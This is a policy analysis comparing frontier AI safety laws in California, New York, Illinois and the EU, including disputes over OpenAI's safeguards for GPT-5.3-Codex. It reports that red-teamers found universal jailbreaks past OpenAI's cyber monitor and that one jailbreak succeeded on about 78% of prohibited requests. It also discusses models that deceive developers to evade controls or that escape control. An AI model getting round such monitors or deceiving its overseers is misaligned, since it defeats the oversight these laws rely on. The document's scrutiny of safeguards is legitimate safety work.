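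Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a full cyberattack, without a person directing it.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. It wasn't certain that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) also notes that the company had "recently realized" that the wording of the third safeguard in the row was ambiguous. According to the card, OpenAI had meant to require safeguards against misalignment only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

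Critics thought the wording was clear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same view in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

### Which reading is better

The critics' reading fits the text better. The third column has no condition about autonomy. The security controls and misuse safeguards in the same cell apply as soon as a model is High, and nothing marks the next item as different. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post written before the dispute, gave the same interpretation of the row, but qualified it with "probably".

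OpenAI's best argument is based on the safeguard's purpose. The middle column links the risk of a model undermining the company's controls to long-range autonomy. A model that can break into a server but loses track of its task after an hour is less likely to sabotage its developer, so it would make sense to require the extra safeguards only for models with both abilities. A court might accept that OpenAI meant this, but would still have to decide whether a company's unpublished intention can narrow the words it published. SB 53 has no rule on this. Its good-faith exception covers statements, and doesn't excuse a developer that sincerely misread its own framework.

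The clause also concerns OpenAI's own large-scale use of the model rather than its release to customers. If OpenAI broke the clause, it did so when its staff began using the model widely without the safeguards, possibly before 5 February. The company monitored all internal use of its Codex models through standard tools, but only after the fact. It acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring would not be enough to support a formal report on the safety of internal deployment.

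An appendix to the framework lists several claims that a developer could prove to meet the High standard for misalignment safeguards, including that the model lacks autonomous capability. So even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have complied by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act autonomously in the relevant way. The two readings differ mainly when OpenAI has not established whether the model has that autonomy, in which case it needs the safeguards on the critics' reading but not on its own.

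OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the results.

The other evidence in the system card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the more realistic multi-stage attacks that the security lab Irregular gave it.

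Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should have treated the model as highly autonomous until it could rule that out. That seems right for consistency, because OpenAI had taken the same approach to the model's hacking ability. The legal argument is weaker, because the framework doesn't clearly require the same caution for autonomy.

### Safeguards that testers defeated

The system card also contains evidence about how well the existing safeguards worked, whereas the Midas Project's complaint was about whether a safeguard had to exist. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that would get past OpenAI's cyber monitor on each of six harmful requests. They found six complete ones and 14 that worked on at least four of the requests. The UK's AI Security Institute took about 10 hours to develop a jailbreak that succeeded on about 78% of a set of prohibited requests, with up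 to 200 tries per request. OpenAI decided that its testers' jailbreaks were no reason to delay the release, because it had other layers of protection and would fix the gaps.

An EU official could ask whether those safeguards were "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", as the Code requires. SB 53 has no equivalent phrase, and it would be hard to claim that OpenAI misled the public about the results, because it disclosed them.

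The attorney general might judge OpenAI's safeguards by the standard in the company's own framework. In it, OpenAI promises that a High model will have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, and SB 53 requires the company to comply with its framework. On that argument, a developer that makes such a promise breaks the law if its safeguards are inadequate.

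The difficulty is that the framework also lets OpenAI decide whether its safeguards are sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges them, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The company would say it complied because the group had reviewed the evidence and found the safeguards sufficient, as it did for this model's cyber safeguards. The attorney general could answer that the promise must require more than a favourable vote, since otherwise OpenAI could satisfy it with any safeguards at all. A court that agreed would still need a way to measure sufficiency. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague", and a judge might well agree.

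### What the penalty can deter

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. That embarrassment may matter more than the fine. Gallagher compares the $1 million cap with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation, and Mowshowitz wrote that he wouldn't have delayed the model by even a day if fines were the only concern.

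He also pointed out that the law punishes OpenAI for making a good commitment and being honest about not meeting it. A competitor whose framework never mentioned misalignment during internal use could have released the same model with the same safeguards and broken no promise. That gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove specific commitments from the next version of its framework. SB 53 requires the company to publish a justification for such a change, which would at least let outsiders see it and object.

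OpenAI's framework contains a much more demanding promise for models at the Critical level. Under the April 2025 version, the company must halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that level. SB 53 makes such a halt a legal duty for as long as the clause remains in the framework. But OpenAI writes the Critical standard itself, so it can end the halt by specifying safeguards it considers good enough. It can also amend the clause if it publishes its reasons.

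## New York and Illinois: state rules and outside audits

New York and Illinois both adopted California's approach, in which a developer writes a safety framework and then has to follow it. New York added an office that can make rules, and Illinois added a yearly outside audit. Either the office or the auditor might be able to say that a developer's safeguards are too weak.

### New York's second version

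Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature still had to pass. She signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, repeals and replaces the original article.

The repeal removed the duty to implement appropriate safeguards and the ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The only deployment ban in the new article prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the state's costs. This ban does not depend on how dangerous the model is.

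The amendment brought New York's law closer to California's, as the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* indicates. A framework must cover the same ten topics in both states. New York also copied California's rules on yearly reviews, misleading statements and justifying changes.

In California the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, including mitigations, but in New York it must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A framework that says only that the company applies mitigations in proportion to the risk it finds arguably describes an approach, but it doesn't describe in detail how the company handles mitigations, because readers can't tell which safeguard follows from which test result. New York's attorney general could seek a penalty against a developer that fails to publish a compliant document.

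But a company could also explain in detail in its framework that it relies on a list of banned words to stop questions about viruses. That would satisfy the New York wording even if the list were easy to get around.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, on the same grounds as in California. If a court found that a company had broken its framework three times, the maximum would be:

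1 + 3 + 3 = $7 million.

In California it would be $3 million.

### Incident reports within 72 hours

A frontier developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to New York, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger prevents a company from delaying the deadline by leaving its internal inquiry open. New York copied California's 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent danger to people.

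The shorter deadline doesn't widen the range of incidents that developers must report. Three of the four kinds involve harm that has already happened:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is hurt.

As in California, the fourth covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A developer whose filter fails every day without hurting anyone would normally have nothing to report, so incident reports are a poor way for officials to discover weak safeguards in time.

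The state must review developers' reports and consider sending them to the attorney general, but the public cannot obtain them under the state's public-records law. From 2028, officials must prepare a yearly report that gives anonymised information about incidents and recommends any changes to the act. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. California could then learn of an incident from New York well before its own 15-day reporting deadline.

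### The new office in New York

The act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office, which the state has named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

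Large developers must file their disclosure statements with DIGIT and renew them every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the reported information changes materially. The statement must give the company's names, addresses and contacts. A private company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. After a hearing, DIGIT can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would enforce registration.

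Developers pay the costs of administering the act, which the department divides among them, so DIGIT could hire expensive technical staff without competing with schools and hospitals for money. The act doesn't specify how to calculate each developer's share.

DIGIT also has more control than its Californian counterpart over when large developers submit summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. A California developer can replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one, but in New York DIGIT has to agree to the change. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the department's current guidance specifies quarterly deadlines.

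### Could New York set minimum mitigations?

The act lets DIGIT adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". DIGIT may also consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples are information after an incident, plans for sharing information, and sending frameworks to the office.

If DIGIT wanted to require every developer to check the identity of people who use advanced biology features, its best argument would start from the definition of a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A document whose safeguards could not mitigate anything would not fit that definition, so the office could argue that setting a minimum implements the act. It could also cite the legislature's finding about due care.

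The argument against the identity-check rule is stronger, and a developer that challenged the rule would probably win. An agency can fill in the details of a duty that the legislature created, but the act contains no duty to have safeguards of a particular strength. The legislature passed such a duty in June 2025 and then repealed it. In describing the extra requirements that DIGIT may consider, the new act mentions only reporting and publication.

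DIGIT has a much stronger legal basis for rules about what developers must disclose. It could define "in detail" so that a framework has to state, for each threshold, which test the developer uses, what score meets the threshold, which safeguards follow and what result would show that they work. The disclosure statement must also contain whatever information the office requires, so DIGIT could perhaps require developers to report in it how often testers had got past each filter.

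Such rules could bind developers as well as inform the public, because a developer has to keep the promises in its framework. Suppose DIGIT requires every framework to state a minimum success rate for filters, and a company writes 90%. If the company then releases a model after its testers find that the filter stops only 70% of dangerous requests, the attorney general could sue without having to prove that 90% was the right standard. The company could avoid this by writing 60%, although it would then have to defend that figure to customers and journalists. New York could therefore force developers to set a measurable standard, but this would not ensure that the standard is high.

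Outside researchers may at least examine these choices. The state has set up the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. According to The Paypers, the center will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and work with DIGIT to review the frameworks that companies submit. Its researchers could conclude that a threshold is too high or a filter too easy to bypass. The act doesn't give DIGIT the power to order changes based on that conclusion, but it could embarrass the company or help the attorney general show that a statement about safety was misleading.

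### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's yearly audit as a significant step beyond the other two states. Cooley sees the audit as a sign of a broader shift from transparency to verification.

The Illinois act requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

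The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must be competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's result. The act doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

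The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. To protect secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The act doesn't mention access to the model, so an auditor who wanted to attack the filter would have to argue that the model counts as necessary material. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has an express power to test models.

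Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Unlike an online platform under the EU's Digital Services Act, the developer doesn't have to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it rejected them.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
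|---|---|---|---|
| Framework describes | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail" how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Protection for staff who report dangers | In the act | Not in the act | In the act |

### What the auditor judges

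The act calls for an independent audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. The auditor's recommendations cover how the developer can improve its policies and processes for ensuring compliance. The report's required contents do not include an assessment of whether the mitigations are strong enough for the risk.

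In the earlier hypothetical example, the developer applied a 5-point margin, and its model fell just short of the biology tier that required stronger safeguards. The auditor checks that the company ran the test, recorded the score correctly and added the margin. The company did all three, so it complied when it released the model with ordinary safeguards. The auditor may think that a competent developer would have used a 10-point margin, which would have triggered the stronger safeguards, but the report doesn't have to mention this. If the company had forgotten the margin altogether, the auditor would have to report any material deviation that resulted.

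Parts of the audit still require the auditor to examine how well the safeguards work. The ban on misleading statements is in the same section of the act, so it falls within the audit. If a company claims that its filter reliably blocks questions about nerve agents, the auditor has to check whether the company's own tests support this. If a company's framework commits it to a result, as OpenAI's does with the words "sufficiently minimize", the auditor also has to decide what would meet that commitment, and the act gives no guidance on this.

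The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The auditor could discover, for example, that only two people are assigned to review all suspicious conversations, or that sales managers can overrule them. But in auditing, internal controls are normally the arrangements that ensure a company does what it is supposed to do. An auditor could therefore find that these controls work perfectly even if the filter the company uses is poor.

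The term "substantially complied" is undefined. Suppose a developer carried out 19 of the 20 measures in its framework but left out the filter on questions about viruses. Counting measures gives 95% compliance, but the missing one might be the most important. A sensible auditor would weigh the measures by their effect on the risk, which requires some judgement about their substance. Even an auditor who reached a favourable overall conclusion would have to describe the missing filter if its absence was material.

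The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer skips the audit or fails to follow its own framework, but an unfavourable report isn't itself a violation. The penalty limits are the same as in New York, $1 million and $3 million. A published list of the ways a developer failed to follow its framework would make those failures much easier to prove. This is probably the audit's main value, because California's attorney general has to find such failures through leaks, complaints or the company's own admissions.

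The Illinois act has no equivalent of New York's rulemaking section, so it gives state officials no clear way to add standards of adequacy that auditors would have to apply. A developer's employees may be better placed than its auditor to report inadequate safeguards. As in California, staff who handle safety incidents can report a serious danger to the state even if the company has complied with the act.

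### California's rules for auditors

Two California laws approved on 9 September 2026 deal with who is fit to audit an AI system, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization". The final text, reproduced by GovBuddy, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for it. An applicant must show technical expertise and independence, and propose the benchmarks and methods it would use. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

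To earn the designation, an organization must have demonstrated expertise in "assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model". This comes closer to judging whether safeguards are adequate than the Illinois audit does, because an assessor can conclude that too much risk remains. But the scheme is voluntary, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, so a developer that expects a bad assessment can choose not to request one.

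Earlier drafts went further. In one, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, a state commission would have published minimum compliance standards and "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially exceed the minimum. Other drafts rewarded developers for certification. In one of these, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The final law has neither the commission nor the presumption. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

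These assessments could therefore come to matter mainly in court. If a model helped a criminal make a poison and the victims sued for negligence, the developer could cite a favourable assessment, and the victims could reply that the assessor never tried to retrain the model to remove its refusals. A developer that had declined an assessment might have to explain why.

The companion law, AB 1405, sets rules for auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The Government Operations Agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit in the state without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so these audits mainly check compliance, as in Illinois. An auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or accept an audit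 if another interest would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general.

Illinois developers will need their first auditors a year before that registry has to open. They may also find it hard to keep those audits independent. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the company's agents after the Hugging Face breach. The model METR used for the analysis came from the same family as one involved in the attack. The Illinois act would probably permit such credits as payment if they didn't depend on the findings. But the developer would still control a resource the auditor needed, and a related model might miss the same things the original did.

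### The federal threat

The federal government could remove many of these state requirements. An executive order that President Trump issued in December 2025 tells federal agencies to contest any state rules on AI that they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says the California and New York laws could be prime targets. It also says the administration's later National Policy Framework calls for federal law to preempt, or override, state AI laws, including those on "AI development".

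An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the state duties continue to bind developers unless a court blocks them or a valid federal law overrides them. A developer that stopped following its framework because of the order would take a considerable legal risk.

The main complaint against the state laws is that developers face what Levi and colleagues call a patchwork of different rules. Mondaq likewise calls New York's act another unique state standard. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues instead that the three laws are similar enough to have become a national standard in practice. DWT seems right about frameworks, since a developer could write one document with the detail New York requires and publish it everywhere. It could also send its incident reports to all three states within 72 hours. The Illinois audit is the largest extra burden, but a company would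 need only one a year.

Pritzker defended state action at the signing, saying that Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but have been unwilling, according to Capitol News Illinois. Both acts let federal rules replace state ones in some cases. New York lets DIGIT accept equivalent federal incident reporting in place of the state's. Illinois would let a developer follow a designated federal standard instead of the state act, but only if that standard is at least substantially equivalent and also requires independent audits.

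If Congress overrode the state laws and put nothing in their place, developers could again treat their frameworks as voluntary wherever no other law bound them. The attorneys general could no longer penalise broken safety promises under these acts. Victims could still sue for negligence if the federal law overrode only the new statutes, but they might not be able to if it also overrode older state rules on compensation.

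## Lighter duties for smaller developers

In laws about AI safeguards, "proportionate" can mean in proportion to the danger of the model or to the size of the company that has to pay for the safeguards. The two meanings usually lead to similar duties, because most small companies build models that can do little harm. They conflict when a small company trains a very capable model, because the safeguards needed for such a dangerous model may be a heavy burden for the company.

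The EU's Code of Practice allows a small developer to simplify some of its reporting and management but still requires it to keep the risk acceptable. The US state laws don't require a developer with $500 million or less in annual revenue to write a safety framework.

### Who counts as small in the EU

The EU defines two categories of smaller company. A small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A small mid-cap enterprise (SMC) exceeds those limits but has fewer than 750 staff and a turnover of up to €150 million, according to the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025). A company with a higher turnover can still qualify as an SMC if its total assets are no more than €129 million, according to Portugal Global's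 *EC proposes to cut in annual administrative cost for companies*.

Because a company needs to meet only one of the two financial limits, a laboratory with 100 staff, no sales and €2 billion of investors' money in the bank is still an SME. But the EU also counts the staff and turnover of companies under common control, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large technology company doesn't qualify.

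The Code used both terms without defining them. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) has since added definitions to Article 3 of the AI Act. Because the Code adopts the Act's definitions wherever they exist, these definitions now determine who qualifies for its lighter duties.

The limits for mid-caps may rise in other EU laws. European Family Businesses' *Small Mid-Caps (SMCs)* (2026), a business association's web page, reports a provisional agreement in June 2026 to set the limits at 1,000 staff and either €200 million of turnover or €172 million of assets. The AI Act's definition refers to the Commission's 2025 recommendation, so higher limits in other laws don't by themselves change who counts as small under the Code.

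### What the Code relaxes

Recital (h) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supports "simplified ways of compliance" for SMEs and SMCs. It gives the example of exempting them from some reporting commitments, and cites Article 56(5) of the AI Act, under which reporting commitments must reflect differences in size and capacity. The commitments themselves don't contain any complete exemption from reporting. They contain these reliefs:

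| Part of the Code | Usual duty | Relief for SMEs and SMCs |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.5, monitoring after release | Give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations | Can ask the AI Office for support or resources |
| Commitment 7, Model Report | Report in full detail | Can give less detail, as far as size and capacity make this necessary |
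| Measure 8.1, oversight | A board committee or independent body | One board member can have primary responsibility |
| Measure 8.1, support and monitoring | An executive who doesn't also run research or products | At least one executive with this task |
| Measure 8.1, assurance | An internal audit function or equivalent | The board periodically reviews risk management itself |
| Appendix 3.5, outside testing | Independent evaluators test the model | Can ask the AI Office for support or resources |

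The AI Office "may" provide the support, so a small developer cannot count on it. The lighter governance duties are more dependable, but they make risk oversight less independent. In a small company, the executive who monitors the risk might also be the head of research, who wants to release the model.

Measures 4.1 to 6.2, which cover risk acceptance and mitigations, give smaller signatories no relief. A small signatory must set measurable risk tiers, apply a safety margin and hold the model back if the risk is unacceptable. Its filters must withstand attack, and it must meet the same standard as Google for protecting its weights, which is to secure them against ten professional hackers.

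The "simplified ways of compliance" in recital (h) do not seem to include simpler safeguards, though a small developer might argue that they do. The recital's example and the article it cites both concern reporting, and the drafters wrote the reliefs into only some measures. The Omnibus takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems. It lets companies fit their quality management to their size, but they must always respect "the degree of rigour and the level of protection required".

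The shorter Model Report could still make weak safeguards harder to spot. If a company summarises its filter tests in a paragraph, an official may not notice that the testers never tried rewording their questions. But Measure 10.1 applies in full to small companies, which must keep detailed descriptions of their tests and safety mitigations and provide them on request. The AI Office can therefore get the details if it knows what to ask for.

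### A higher maximum fine for models than for chatbots

The AI Act is surprisingly harsh on small developers when it comes to fines. Under Article 101, the maximum for a general-purpose model is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 million:

3% × €40 million = €1.2 million.

The maximum is therefore €15 million, or 37.5% of the company's annual turnover.

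Article 99, which covers breaches involving AI systems, already capped fines for SMEs at the lower of the two amounts. The Omnibus extends this rule to SMCs for most breaches but leaves Article 101 unchanged. If the company built a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office could therefore fine it up to €1.2 million for most breaches involving the chatbot, but up to €15 million for failing to mitigate the model's systemic risks.

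Any fine must still be proportionate, so the Commission could justify taking more than a third of a company's turnover only for a very serious breach. But a small developer cannot assume that its size limits the fine to 3% of turnover.

### What a smaller developer owes in California

Under SB 53, a frontier developer that isn't large must still:

- publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model;
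- report critical safety incidents;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk;
- let staff who deal with such risks report dangers without retaliation, and tell them about this right.

The transparency report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer could fill in all seven without revealing whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Only large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments.

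The duties that remain are also hard to enforce. The act's penalty section applies only to "a large frontier developer", so the attorney general couldn't seek a penalty under it if a smaller company broke the act by lying about its safeguards. The attorney general might try the state's general law against unlawful business practices instead. Employees can still sue any frontier developer that retaliates against them.

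A growing company also gets some delay before the heavier duties begin, because the revenue test is based on the preceding calendar year. If a start-up releases a popular product in January 2027 and earns $600 million by December, it becomes a large developer only in 2028. For up to a year, millions of people could use its model before it has to publish a framework.

### New York's move from computing costs to revenue

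New York's amended RAISE Act divides developers in much the same way. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, all frontier developers must publish basic information about their models and report critical safety incidents. Unlike California, New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, so a university could train a dangerous frontier model and have no duties under the act.

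The June 2025 version of the act defined a large developer as a company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. The March 2026 amendment replaced this with California's test of more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The change helps start-ups that spend heavily before they earn much. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 10^26 operations on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour. These figures are invented but plausible:

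10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69.4 million chip-hours;

69.4 million × $2 = about $139 million.

The start-up would have been a large developer under the old test, but its $45 million in revenue is far below the new threshold. A bank with $10 billion in revenue that trained a frontier model for $70 million on cheaper chips would be a large developer under the new test but not the old one. Morrison Foerster says the change narrows the group of large developers overall.

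The revenue test has practical advantages. A company knows on 1 January whether it passed $500 million the year before, but it may not know what a training run will cost until the run is finished. The old test would also have covered fewer models as computing became cheaper. But revenue is a poor measure of what a company can afford when investors are paying for its computers. A $1 billion investment doesn't count as revenue, and the investor's own revenue counts only if the two companies are affiliates, which requires control.

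### One small firm under both systems

A hypothetical firm has 150 staff and a turnover of €40 million, and trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations. In the EU, the firm is an SME, but its model is far above the threshold at which the AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities. In California and New York, the firm is a frontier developer but not a large one.

| | EU, if the firm signs the Code | California | New York |
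|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Required, normally with outside evaluators | Not required | Not required |
| Report on the model | To the AI Office, justifying why the risk is acceptable, in reduced detail if necessary | Public, with seven basic facts | Public, with basic facts |
| Initial incident report | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
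| Strength of safeguards | Enough to make the risk acceptable | No requirement in the act | No requirement in the act |

Suppose the model can guide a novice through making a virus, and its only safeguard is a filter that testers bypass nine times out of ten. In the EU, the firm couldn't credibly call that risk acceptable, so it would have to improve the safeguards or withhold the model. Even if it hadn't signed the Code, Article 55 would still require it to mitigate the risk.

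In California, the firm could publish its seven facts and release the model the same day. It couldn't claim that the filter was reliable, but it wouldn't have to mention the filter. New York's act wouldn't stop the release either. If someone used the model in an attack, the victims could sue for negligence, although a firm this size could pay only a tiny part of the damage.

If the firm also sells the model in the EU, it may well use the same safeguards everywhere, and Americans would benefit from the European rules. The difference matters most if the firm stays out of the EU market.

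### Whether size should matter

The usual case for size relief is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, pressed for such relief and says in *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026) that it told the Commission the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were disproportionate for small companies. Those rules are separate from the ones for general-purpose models, but model developers face similar costs.

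The Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. If a developer puts three people on each of the Code's four specified risks for that long, the work takes:

3 × 20 × 4 = 240 working days.

At 220 working days per person a year, a company of 150 people has 33,000 working days, so the tests take about 0.7% of its staff time. A company of 5,000 people would spend 0.02%. The small company's share is 33 times larger, but still manageable for one that has just spent $139 million on training. Hiring people who can test for biological weapons may be harder than paying them. The Code encourages developers to share test methods and equipment, which would help with both hiring and cost.

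Supporters of relief also worry about competition. Portugal Global describes the Commission's concern about a "cliff-edge" at 250 staff, where a sharp increase in duties can discourage companies from growing. California's $500 million threshold creates a similar jump. But if the threshold were lowered to zero, smaller developers would face the same duties as large ones, and a few rich companies might have frontier AI to themselves.

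The main argument against lighter duties for smaller developers is that the harm a model could do, such as helping someone make a deadly virus, doesn't depend on how many staff its developer has. Governor Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047. The California Legislature accepted part of it in SB 53. In the bill's findings, it favoured sparing "smaller companies behind the frontier" but acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that this may require new legislation.

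A small company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations isn't obviously behind the frontier, so the legislature's reason for sparing small companies hardly applies to it. The EU's approach is better for such a company because shorter reports and simpler management save it money without letting it release a model with a useless filter. California could similarly require every frontier developer to have a framework but let smaller developers write a shorter one.

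### Are there any developers in the gap?

The best-known frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all have revenues far above $500 million. Low sales of its own would not be enough to put xAI below that threshold, because the revenue of affiliates such as X also counts. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold very little is the most likely to fall into the gap in the US state laws.

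Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a start-up has crossed 10^26 operations, because private companies often don't publish their revenue or the computing power they use. New York must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, but no such list exists for smaller ones. A company that published a transparency report for a frontier model in California but no framework would be a good candidate for a smaller developer above the threshold. The legislature described dangerous models from smaller companies as a future possibility, which suggests it thought few or no companies were in this position in 2025.

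California's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions every year. It must try to keep the definition of a large developer focused on "well-resourced frontier developers" and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A start-up that can spend $139 million on one training run is well resourced in any ordinary sense, so the department would have good reason to recommend counting a company's funding or computing spending as well as its revenue.

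## What developers have promised in their frameworks

Under the EU Code and the state laws, large developers choose most of their own thresholds and safeguards, so much depends on what each company wrote in its framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Nvidia. Their promises differ widely, and several companies have loosened theirs since 2024.

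### Five frameworks on cyberattacks

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the frameworks in force in early June 2026, with comments from a panel of seven outside experts. On cyberattacks, five leading developers compare as follows:

| Framework | Cyber tier | Promise at that tier | Who decides whether to go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026) | Several tiers | No binding mitigations, according to Gallagher | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under a separate voluntary policy |
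| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | High and Critical, defined by the attacks a model can automate | High: security controls and safeguards against misuse. Critical: a halt in development until OpenAI has specified stronger safeguards | Leadership, which can override the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) | A "critical capability level" for misuse | Security matched to a scale devised by the research organisation RAND | Unclear who could stop a release against executives' wishes |
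| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework (April 2026) | Catastrophic outcomes, with thresholds that a reviewer called undisclosed | Mitigation strategies for cyber risk | No power for the board over releases |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Cyber skills listed as a concern, without threat modelling | No procedure linking thresholds to release decisions | Nobody named |

OpenAI's promise is the most specific of the five, and specific enough that a watchdog could accuse the company of breaking it over GPT-5.3-Codex. That accusation would be hard to make against xAI, whose thresholds the panel considered "effectively non-binding".

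The companies also set different thresholds for harm. Anthropic's compliance framework covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, much like California's SB 53. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage could therefore be catastrophic under SB 53 but fall far below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI might still apply stronger safeguards to a model capable of such an attack, because its High tier depends on what the model can do.

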